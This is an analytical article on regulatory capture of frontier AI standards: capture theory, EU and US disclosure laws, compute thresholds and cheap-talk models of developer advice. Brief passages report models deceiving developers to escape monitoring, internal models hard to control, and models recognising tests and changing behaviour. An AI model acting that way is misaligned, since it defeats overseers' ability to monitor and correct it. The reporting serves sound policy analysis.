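# Regulatory capture of AI standards through information asymmetry and intermediaries

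## Capture, standards and intermediaries

Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence on those who make or enforce the rules leads to policy that goes against the public interest. Economists and political scientists developed the idea for railways, airlines and trucking. It is now a common charge in arguments over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A few developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train these models.

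A government that wants to set standards for AI developers faces an information asymmetry, because a developer knows more than the government about what its models can do, how it tested them and what a given rule would cost. A standard here means a written technical or organisational specification, voluntary or backed by law, for judging an AI system or its developer. Officials who write or approve standards lack some of the facts they need, and they get many of them through intermediaries, the people and organisations who carry, interpret or check information between regulator and company. Intermediaries include lobbyists, consultants, members of standards committees, outside evaluators and industry bodies. They sometimes leave the regulator better informed, but companies also sometimes use them to shape the rules in their own favour.

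### What counts as capture

The definition above follows *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Capture occurs only when industry influence on policymakers produces a policy outcome that contravenes the public interest. This excludes bad laws that no company pushed for and good laws that companies lobbied for successfully. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, because companies have technical knowledge that regulators need.

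The harmful outcome can lie in the content of a rule, such as a product standard that favours particular companies. It can also lie in enforcement, when an agency makes exceptions for some firms, or in the structure of regulation, when an agency lacks the money to act. Wei and colleagues list 15 mechanisms of influence, from campaign donations to friendships between officials and executives. Three of them make up information capture, in which a company gains influence by controlling what regulators learn: it can frame the problem, withhold or select facts, or send more material than officials can digest. In other, indirect mechanisms, a company influences an auditor or a standards body, which then influences the policymaker. Under the test, a compliant auditor amounts to capture only if policy changes as a result.

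The modern theory of regulatory capture began with the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation*, published in 1971, which argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it then operates mainly for their benefit. Stigler wanted to explain why an industry strong enough to win favours from the state would not simply ask for cash. He reasoned that a subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it, whereas a restriction on newcomers keeps the gain among existing firms. American oil refiners therefore preferred import quotas, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, to a cash payment that would have been worth as much to the industry at half the cost. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory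 of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although later writers attached it to the article.

Stigler also proposed a way of finding capture, and this part has aged less well. He thought one should deduce the real purpose of a regulation from its effects: look at who gains. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will always succeed. They define capture as a process that consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should meet three demands:

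- state a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the shift and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Few cases pass. In their view, the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest, but even there the third point is still hard to prove. A letter of 1892, long cited by scholars as a sign of early capture, is suggestive but falls well short of proof. In it, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to keep the new Interstate Commerce Commission, since it would satisfy the public while supervising the railroads in name only. The letter shows what one interested observer expected the commission to become, but it is not direct evidence of how the commission behaved.

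Requiring intent matters a good deal when the problem is information asymmetry. Suppose an engineer from a large developer sits on a standards committee and sincerely believes that her company's existing tests are the best available. The committee has no other source, so it adopts them, and they turn out to miss a serious danger. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture unless the company knowingly pushed the standard away from the public interest. Wei and colleagues do not make intent a separate element, but they describe companies as exerting influence in order to achieve the outcome, so the case is borderline under their test. A looser reading catches more of the harm that an information gap can do, but it also produces more false alarms. Carpenter and Moss openly accept that their stricter test may miss real cases, because they think observers currently see capture far too often.

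They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, special interests reduce a regulation's net benefit, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the rule or replacing it entirely. Under this distinction, company influence on a rule is not enough reason to abolish it, though that inference has been common since Stigler.

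All of this assumes some account of the public interest, and there is no agreed one for AI. Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews produced 14 different goals for regulation. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that one workable yardstick is the purpose written into statutes that a legislature has passed and courts have upheld. Critics of European standards can therefore measure them against the purpose of the EU's AI Act. The yardstick is much less helpful in the United States, where Congress has passed no general law on frontier models and the parties disagree about what the public interest is.

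### Too strict or too weak

People who allege capture in AI policy often mean opposite things by it. In Stigler's version, large companies welcome strict rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. In what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, companies weaken the rules or their enforcement until the rules cost them little and protect no one.

The dispute in late 2026 over Anthropic's proposals is a clear case of the first charge. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators embedded in the laboratories and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios story. Sacks wrote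 that these were fixed costs, which a big laboratory with a single family of models could absorb but the makers of many small custom models could not. An opinion column, Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), added that Amodei had asked for audits but not for product liability, which would fall on Anthropic because its cost would grow with what a product does.

The charge is right that an audit costing every developer the same amount takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. Whether this keeps anyone out of the market depends on who has to be audited. If a rule applies only above a high threshold of computing power or spending, most start-ups never have to pay for an audit. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought talk of entry barriers was misplaced when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Safety advocates respond that small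 models carry risks too, especially those that anyone can download and alter, so exempting small developers is riskier than it sounds.

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that the gains from a badly designed technology rule go to a few large firms, each with good reason to lobby, while the costs are spread across a public with little reason to organise. He adds that agencies short of expertise must turn to the regulated industry for guidance, and concludes that legislatures should mostly leave new technology to general law such as tort and contract. The premise about expertise is strong, but the conclusion does not follow from it alone, since an agency that depends on industry for facts can as easily write a rule that is too lax. Even sceptics of central regulation disagree about the historical record. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*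 (2025) opposes a single government regulator for AI, yet holds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades.

The second charge has more support among the people Wei and colleagues interviewed, most of whom feared weak rules or none. It can apply even to a company that publicly supports regulation. In *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the two companies appeared to be setting the terms of their own safety protocols by calling for oversight. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models.

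A standard can be both too burdensome and too lax. For example, an audit with heavy paperwork and a low pass mark would burden small developers and still let dangerous models through. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some accusations of capture made by companies with a stake in the result, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as one example.

A rule that matches a company's wishes does little to show that the company captured the regulator. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of public comments on American AI rules, takes this point from Carpenter. The company may want the rule because it already complies, expects a worse rule otherwise, or shares the public's concern. The regulator may have reached the same view from other evidence or by mistake.

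Stigler's study of trucking shows the difference between evidence that is consistent with capture and evidence that comes closer to proving it. He compared the weight limits that 48 American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railway journeys were long, so that trucks competed less with trains. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half the variation between states. That pattern fits railway influence, but a state could also have arrived at it by weighing farmers' needs against damage to its roads. Texas and Louisiana, however, had a rule that concern for roads cannot explain. They allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks serving one railway station but only 7,000 pounds on trucks serving two or more, which competed with the railway.

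### How a standard gains force

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) describes standards as commonly agreed ways of doing something, usually developed by consensus in a standards development organisation. Some are technical, such as a uniform procedure for testing safety, while others cover management, such as who in a company must assess risk and how. Most standards start out voluntary, but they can come to bind companies in practice by at least three routes.

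**Citation in law.** The European Union has the most formal procedure. Its AI Act states requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to standards, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, requests from recognised European standards organisations. For AI, it has asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, to cover ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. A joint technical committee drafts the text. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers and counsellors but do not draft. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard with full legal effect. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the law presumes it meets the requirements the standard covers. An authority that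 disagrees has to prove that the company does not meet them.

That shift in the burden of proof makes the drafting of standards especially important. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, and a standard must turn that phrase into something a company can measure. Whoever chooses the measure largely decides what the law requires. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the Act relies on standards and codes of practice more heavily than earlier EU product rules did, and gives industry a substantial role in shaping both.

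The standards now in preparation cover high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the general-purpose models that frontier developers build. For those models, the EU relies on a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission has endorsed but which carries no presumption of conformity.

**Government reference to voluntary guidance.** The United States has no equivalent system for AI. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as guidance that companies may ignore without penalty. Such guidance matters more when another part of government refers to it. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed the NIST framework, the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework.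 The European Commission, by contrast, judged that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the AI Act and asked for a new standard. The same standard can therefore help protect a company in one jurisdiction and fall short in another, depending on whether an official compared it with the law's purpose.

**Adoption in the market.** A standard can also spread with no official involved. An insurer may refuse to cover a developer that skips a given test, and a hospital or ministry may write a specification into its purchase contracts. Sometimes one firm's product becomes the norm through wide use. Mueller and Yoo cite CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running computations on its graphics chips. Under the two-part test, none of this is capture by itself, since there is no policy outcome. It could count as capture once a regulator adopts the market practice as a rule, though companies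 may have set the content years earlier.

Mueller and Yoo still favour private standards for AI, although they concede that standards bodies are open to capture and that those with the deepest expertise often have interests at odds with the public's. They argue that legislatures and agencies have weaknesses too, above all slowness and lack of technical knowledge, and that it is a fallacy to reject standards for falling short of an ideal that no institution reaches. This is fair, but it makes the case for standards depend on who takes part in drafting them and who checks the result.

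### The regulator, the intermediary and the target

Traditional accounts of regulation have two parties, a regulator that makes rules and a target that must follow them. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds an intermediary between them and writes the relationship as R–I–T. Regulators bring in an intermediary because it has something they lack: staff and access on the ground, expertise, independence, or legitimacy with those affected. Targets can also send complaints back to the regulator, either directly or through the intermediary, which may filter out special pleading or add some of its own.

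The model focuses on the period after a regulator has adopted a rule, when inspectors and certifiers check compliance. With frontier AI, much of the information passes earlier, mainly from developers to regulators, while officials are still working out what a sensible rule would be. The main intermediaries fit into the model as follows.

| Intermediary | Who typically engages it | What it does between regulator and developer |
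|---|---|---|
| Lobbyist | Developers, investors, trade associations | Brings officials a client's account of risks and costs |
| Consultant | Governments, companies, or both | Supplies analysis that an agency or firm lacks the staff to produce |
| Committee expert | A standards body, often with an employer paying for the time | Turns a legal requirement into a specification |
| Outside evaluator | A developer that grants access, or a government | Tests models or examines safety practices and reports the findings |
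| Industry body | Its member companies | Speaks for its members and sometimes writes rules for them |

The roles of regulator, intermediary and target overlap. A committee expert who interprets a vague requirement in effect acts as a second regulator, and an industry body that writes rules for its own members is both regulator and target.

Adding an intermediary creates more ways for one party to dominate another. A developer can win over the regulator directly, as in Stigler's account, or it can win over the intermediary. The second may be easier, especially if the developer pays for the service and can switch to a more lenient competitor. An intermediary can also steer the regulator for its own ends. Abbott and Levi-Faur note that inspection firms prefer document checks because these cost less than on-site checks, and that the firms urge regulators to write rules that suit this preference.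 An auditor of AI developers would have the same reason to favour a standard that requires a risk policy to exist over one that requires the policy to work. A regulator can also dominate the intermediary and use it to appear active while nobody examines anything closely.

The third party can also make capture harder. A developer that has to mislead both an agency and an independent evaluator, each watching the other, has a harder task than one that deals with the agency alone. Much therefore depends on who chose the intermediary and how, which *Enriching the RIT Framework* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) highlights among its lessons for policy. An evaluator that a developer picks, pays and can dismiss has the same role in the framework as one that a government appoints, but much less freedom to report bad news.

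## What developers know that governments cannot see

Developers know more than governments about their models, how their own staff use them, and the cost and feasibility of safeguards. They also have more of the skill needed to interpret this information. A law that requires a company to hand over a test result does not give officials the skill to understand it.

Three laws contain most of the disclosure duties enacted as of late 2026. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Code of Practice spells out the duties for companies that sign it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed that December and is due to take effect in January 2027. Both state laws put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue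 above $500 million.

| Kind of information | What the laws require | What stays voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| The model: capabilities, training compute, test failures | EU: technical documentation on request, plus a detailed report when a Code signatory puts a model on the market. California and New York: a public report at release, plus reports of serious incidents | Scores of unreleased models; publication of training compute |
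| Its use inside the company | EU: mainly a general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. California and New York: confidential quarterly summaries of the risks | How many AI agents run, what they do and how much research they lead |
| Cost and feasibility of safeguards | A description of the safeguards, without their cost | Budgets, delays and rejected alternatives |
| Skill to interpret the rest | Nothing | Briefings and explanations by company staff |

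### Models that stay inside the company

A developer's public products are a poor guide to how capable its internal models are. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published internal measurements from Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese account of his post, gives the models' scores on an in-house index that combines many benchmarks. Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, scored 179.4, while two internal models, from September and November, scored 181.8 and 186.3. Anthropic had a model in September that beat the best one it had released by early December, and outsiders learned its score only because the company chose to publish it. Axios had reported in November that both Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful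 than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

Leaving such models out also makes progress look slower than it is. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that the recent acceleration shows up only when one counts the internal models. Even an official who follows public releases closely could misjudge both how capable the technology is and how fast it is improving.

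Disclosure duties mostly begin at release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the rules as of January 2026. California and New York require a public transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model, and both define deployment as making the model available to a third party. Developers must also report serious incidents, even if the model never leaves the company, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours where someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a bad test result is not necessarily an incident. California's definition includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring but excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, even though developers are most likely to find the behaviour in such tests.

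Internal use is even harder to observe. A model that only employees use doesn't generate the user complaints, press coverage and outside research that a public product does, none of which depends on the developer's cooperation. Internal models may also be riskier than public ones. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that internal systems can have access to private code and the ability to start training runs.

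Both state laws address this by requiring large developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. However, the agency doesn't receive the underlying data, and neither law provides an independent way to check the summary. Developers must also review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to need a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a developer assesses in January and then retrains daily throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, even though the developer could truthfully describe each change as minor.

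European law may reach further on paper. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and Kwon and Casper argue that this includes most models developers use internally, though nobody has tested that reading. The Code of Practice requires its most detailed document, the Model Report, only when a company places a model on the market. For an internal model, the Commission mainly receives the company's safety framework, which the Code describes as high-level, and reports of any serious incident.

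### The circular problem

A regulator normally establishes that a law applies to a company, then demands documents, checks compliance and enforces the law. Kwon and Casper argue that this sequence can fail at the first step when a company doesn't release its model. Whether the law applies depends on facts such as the model's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it), capabilities and use, but the regulator can compel the company to reveal these facts only after establishing that the law applies.

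Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced systems to give the Department of Energy code, training data and model weights on request. In principle, this goes far beyond the summaries provided under state laws. But the department cannot request these materials from a company it does not know is covered. The bill's ban on deploying non-compliant systems would not help, because it applies only once a system leaves the developer's custody. A company could run a powerful system internally for years, in breach of the duty to participate, and the department would find out only from a whistleblower or if the system was eventually released.

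New York partly remedies this by requiring large developers to register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and to renew the registration every two years. California has no register, but unlike New York's act, its law protects employees who work on serious safety risks and report concerns. The EU also relies first on developers, who must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the Act's compute threshold. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel.

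The circularity matters less for the best-known companies than Kwon and Casper's general account suggests, because officials can suspect from public information that OpenAI or Google trains frontier models. Identifying these companies' individual models is harder, since a register of developers does not list their unreleased systems, and an agency that can demand documents still has to know which ones to ask for. A little-known developer with no public product could escape notice altogether.

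### What safeguards cost and who can judge the evidence

None of the three laws requires developers to disclose what a safeguard costs, how much it slows their work or which alternatives they rejected. Yet arguments about regulation often depend on these facts, as in the dispute over whether mandatory audits would overburden small developers. The European Code also lets signatories define their own risk levels and criteria for accepting risk. The Commission can read the result, but it has little basis for saying that a stricter choice was affordable.

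In a debate between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026, for example, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would hold back at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's Kaplan objected that a cap on loss would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards, and that this could be more dangerous. 机器之心 reports that his evidence came from four Claude models that went through the later stage together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour in automated audits fell from 3.19 for the model with the weakest pretraining to 2.67 for the one with the strongest. Kaplan called the evidence preliminary, since the model with the lowest score was also the most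 likely to recognise that it was being tested.

He may well be right, but a company with a direct stake in the rule supplied the main evidence about the rule's side effects, and no agency has the models, training runs or computing power to repeat the comparison. The same problem would arise with almost any proposed limit on how developers train models.

The episode also shows that facts are of limited use without the skill to interpret them. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower, and so better, pretraining loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902). But o3 scored higher on Anthropic's capability index, 149 against 137, because reinforcement learning had improved it in ways that pretraining loss does not measure. An official with only the loss figures would have restrained the weaker model and let the stronger one pass. Kaplan adds that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost,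 because customers do not pay for a low loss. A regulator would have to understand training well to notice this.

Skilled outsiders can learn a lot about AI progress once they have data. OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models on 22 November 2026. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used them to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR. Even specialists can misjudge the pace of progress when they lack data. When METR studied research inside Anthropic and found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, Mowshowitz noted that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

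### What developers publish by choice

Much of the public evidence about frontier development comes from companies that chose to release it. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how much research AI does, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August, up from none in February, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. "Led" meant that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work. Anthropic urged other developers to publish the same measures regularly.

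These figures go well beyond what the state laws make public. But the company chose the measures, defined what it means for a model to lead, and can stop publishing whenever it likes. An agency that relies on the figures lets a regulated company choose the evidence, which is one route to information capture. This is a reason to make such reporting compulsory and use a common method, as Anthropic itself has come close to proposing, rather than to distrust the numbers.

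Comparisons between companies are rare. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues found an average score of 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, scored in the middle. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release.

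The fall in the average score overstates how much developers' behaviour changed, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The index also counts only public disclosure, so a developer's score doesn't reflect what it tells governments in private. It scores disclosure about released flagship models, so it is a poor guide to unreleased ones.

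### A threshold at 10²⁶ operations

Training compute became the usual legal test because it is a single number that a company can calculate before a model is finished. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using it as a first filter to identify models that warrant notification and closer study, and advised regulators to update the threshold and add other measures over time. Compute was a reasonable proxy for capability when the EU drafted its AI Act. Pretraining then made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, and more of it reliably meant a more capable model.

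The American and EU laws count slightly different operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. New York's definition follows California's. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the Act's recitals include the generation of synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes to train another. California's text does not mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue that the computing used to generate it falls outside the total. Epoch AI warns that regulatory counts often miss such methods, which can use a lot of computing power and make models considerably stronger.

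On 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post citing a clarification on social media, Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. The figure therefore appears close to what California counts, though the post does not settle the question of synthetic data.

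A reply in the same thread shows how outsiders go wrong. The commenter Vladimir Nesov had tried to work out the size of Anthropic's Opus 4 models from what the company charges for them, with assumptions about its profit margins and how efficiently it uses its chips. A common approximation then gives training compute:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the adjustable numbers that a model uses to process each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Nesov had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens. That implied roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the threshold. After the disclosure, he revised his guess to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens. That implied about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. Both sets of assumptions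 were plausible from outside, and Anthropic had published nothing that would have let outsiders choose between them.

Legislators had at least one public clue about this before California adopted the 10²⁶ threshold in 2025. The threshold first appeared in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked. In March 2025, the business professor Ethan Mollick added a note to an article, which Willison (2025) quotes. The note said Anthropic had told him that its Sonnet 3.7 model did not count as a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. A careful legislator could have learned from this that a leading model was still below the threshold, and would have had good reason to expect its successors to cross it.

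*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Such forecasts are based on estimates of how much training compute existing models used, so any overestimate carries over into the forecast.

Outsiders could not have known how much training compute most models used, because developers keep the figure secret from competitors. Kaplan credits later improvements in algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, but in 2025 those improvements were still in the future, and Anthropic's remark about bigger models suggests that the company did not foresee how far algorithms would improve. The error in the threshold therefore came partly from information asymmetry and partly from ordinary uncertainty. A duty to report training compute would have reduced the asymmetry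 and would at least have shown regulators the improvement in algorithms as it happened.

Anthropic may still be covered by SB 53 despite the disclosure. One model above the line is enough to make a company a frontier developer, and "most" leaves room for some above it, perhaps the large Fable models, as Nesov suggests. But the duties that attach to each frontier model, such as the transparency report, do not apply to models below the line. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that reliance on the threshold had already left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

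The case is weak evidence of capture. Anthropic supported SB 53 while knowing figures that legislators did not, but it described the 10²⁶ threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has asked for 10²⁵ instead, and it expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most developers because it believes it trains more efficiently. The case does show that a rule can miss many of the models it was written for even when no one has manipulated it, and that the regulator may learn of this only when a company chooses to disclose it.

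### Secrecy and shared ignorance

Developers have real reasons to withhold some information. Training methods are valuable trade secrets, and publishing them could help less careful companies or hostile states catch up. When Anthropic redacted much of METR's report on its research, McCandlish defended the decision in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing what was driving the acceleration would risk showing others how to go faster, which would worsen the dangers that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

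The security argument is a good reason not to publish everything, but a much weaker reason not to tell a regulator. California's quarterly summaries are already confidential, and an agency could receive training compute figures or test results on the same terms. The argument is stronger if the agency cannot protect what it receives, since a government file of every developer's methods would be an attractive target for spies. That would justify collecting less or inspecting documents on the company's premises, but not letting the developer choose what to disclose, because its judgement can change quickly. A month after defending the redactions, McCandlish released the training compute figures and said that the issue now mattered more than the competitive disadvantage of revealing them.

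Developers do not fully understand their models either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, distinguishes this kind of ignorance from secrecy. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque mainly because its maker claims trade secrecy, and a reviewer with statistical training could assess it if given access. A frontier model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, so that even complete access to its weights and training logs does not reveal how it will act elsewhere. The distinction is useful because it shows that forced disclosure can be enough to assess COMPAS but not a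 frontier model, though Rost ranks six cases on his own judgement and offers the pattern only as a hypothesis.

Even when neither developers nor regulators understand a result, developers are better placed to investigate it. They can rerun the test, retrain the model or ask the engineer who built it, while an agency has to ask the developer. Developers' reports may also leave out uncertainty. A quarterly summary can present a disputed interpretation of ambiguous evidence as a finding, and an official who never sees the underlying data cannot tell that the company's own researchers disagreed.

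## How an information gap changes a rule: formal models

A company that knows more than its regulator may inform it or mislead it, and economists have built formal models to work out when it will do each. The classic ones date from the 1980s and describe experts who advise a decision-maker, or agencies that supervise a monopoly. In one model, a company with a stake in the rule gives vague advice. In another, an agency discovers the company's secret and hides it from the legislature. In a third, the agency never investigates, because it loses nothing by passing on the company's own account.

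### Vague advice from an interested expert

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who must act on it. The sender gives up nothing by sending a message and the receiver cannot check it, which economists call cheap talk. The two sides want somewhat different actions, and both know it.

Suppose a regulator must set a limit on some risky practice, from 0 (strictest) to 1 (loosest). The best limit for the regulator, θ, depends on facts that only the company knows. To the regulator, every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The company wants a looser limit, θ + b, where b is its bias, set here at 0.1. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the limit it wants and the limit it gets, so one large error is worse than several small ones that add up to the same distance.

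The company cannot credibly report an exact number. If the regulator believed the report, a company that knew the right limit was 0.5 would report 0.6. A regulator that expected this would subtract 0.1, the company would then add 0.2, and so on until the reports carried no information. The company can still credibly give coarser advice, such as "tight" or "loose", and the regulator then sets the limit in the middle of the range that the word implies.

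Call the boundary between the two words a. After "tight", the regulator knows that θ lies between 0 and a, and sets a/2. After "loose", it sets (1 + a)/2. A company exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between the two limits, so its ideal, a + 0.1, has to lie halfway between them:

a + 0.1 = ½ × [a/2 + (1 + a)/2]

This gives a = 0.3, and the regulator sets the limit at either 0.15 or 0.65. A company that knows the right limit is 0.2 would like 0.3. Because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, the company admits that the limit should be tight. This pattern is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its behaviour while the other's stays the same. If the company wanted a limit 0.1 stricter than the regulator did, the boundary would be 0.7.

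"Tight" is the more informative word because it narrows the truth to a range of 0.3, while "loose" leaves a range of 0.7. Advice that goes against the company's interest is more precise than advice that serves it, so a regulator learns more when a developer admits that a model needs strict controls than when it says that light ones will do.

A third word would not work. The indifference condition makes each range 4b wider than the one below it, or 0.4 wider in this case. Three ranges would have widths of x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8, which add up to more than the whole scale even if x is zero. In general, a company can use N words only if

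2N(N − 1)b < 1

so that two words require a bias below 1/4 and three require one below 1/12.

The average squared error within a range of width w is w²/12, and θ falls in that range with probability w. The regulator's expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. With no advice, it would set 0.5 every time and lose 1/12, or about 0.083. The company's one-word message, though slanted, removes more than 60% of the loss. This is the best case, because there is always another equilibrium in which the regulator ignores the company and the company has no reason to say anything useful. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem.

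The company's bias also hurts it. Its expected loss is 0.031 + 0.1², or about 0.041, but would be only 0.01 if the regulator always knew θ and set the limit there. The company would therefore gain by committing to honest reporting before it learns θ. Once it knows θ, it may regret that commitment, so a government has a reason to settle disclosure duties before the results come in.

### Letting the expert write the rule

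A regulator could instead let the company choose the limit. The company would always set it at θ + 0.1, so the regulator would lose 0.1² = 0.01, less than a third of its loss with advice. Although this limit is always shifted by 0.1 in the company's favour, it reflects everything the company knows, whereas the company's advice leaves out most of that detail.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that delegation beats communication as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. In the uniform case, a regulator that decides alone always loses 0.083.

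| Bias | Words the company can credibly use | Loss with advice | Loss with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.090 |

The regulator does better to delegate to the company until the bias, b, reaches about 0.289, where b² equals 1/12. Above that, it does better to ignore the company and guess.

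Dessein's argument is the strongest theoretical case for leaving technical standards to industry, but it depends on how far developers' preferences differ from the public's, which nobody has measured for any AI developer. On his reasoning, letting signatories of the European Code of Practice define their own risk levels is sensible if developers want nearly what the public wants and officials are very unsure of the facts, but a mistake if developers would accept far more risk than the public would.

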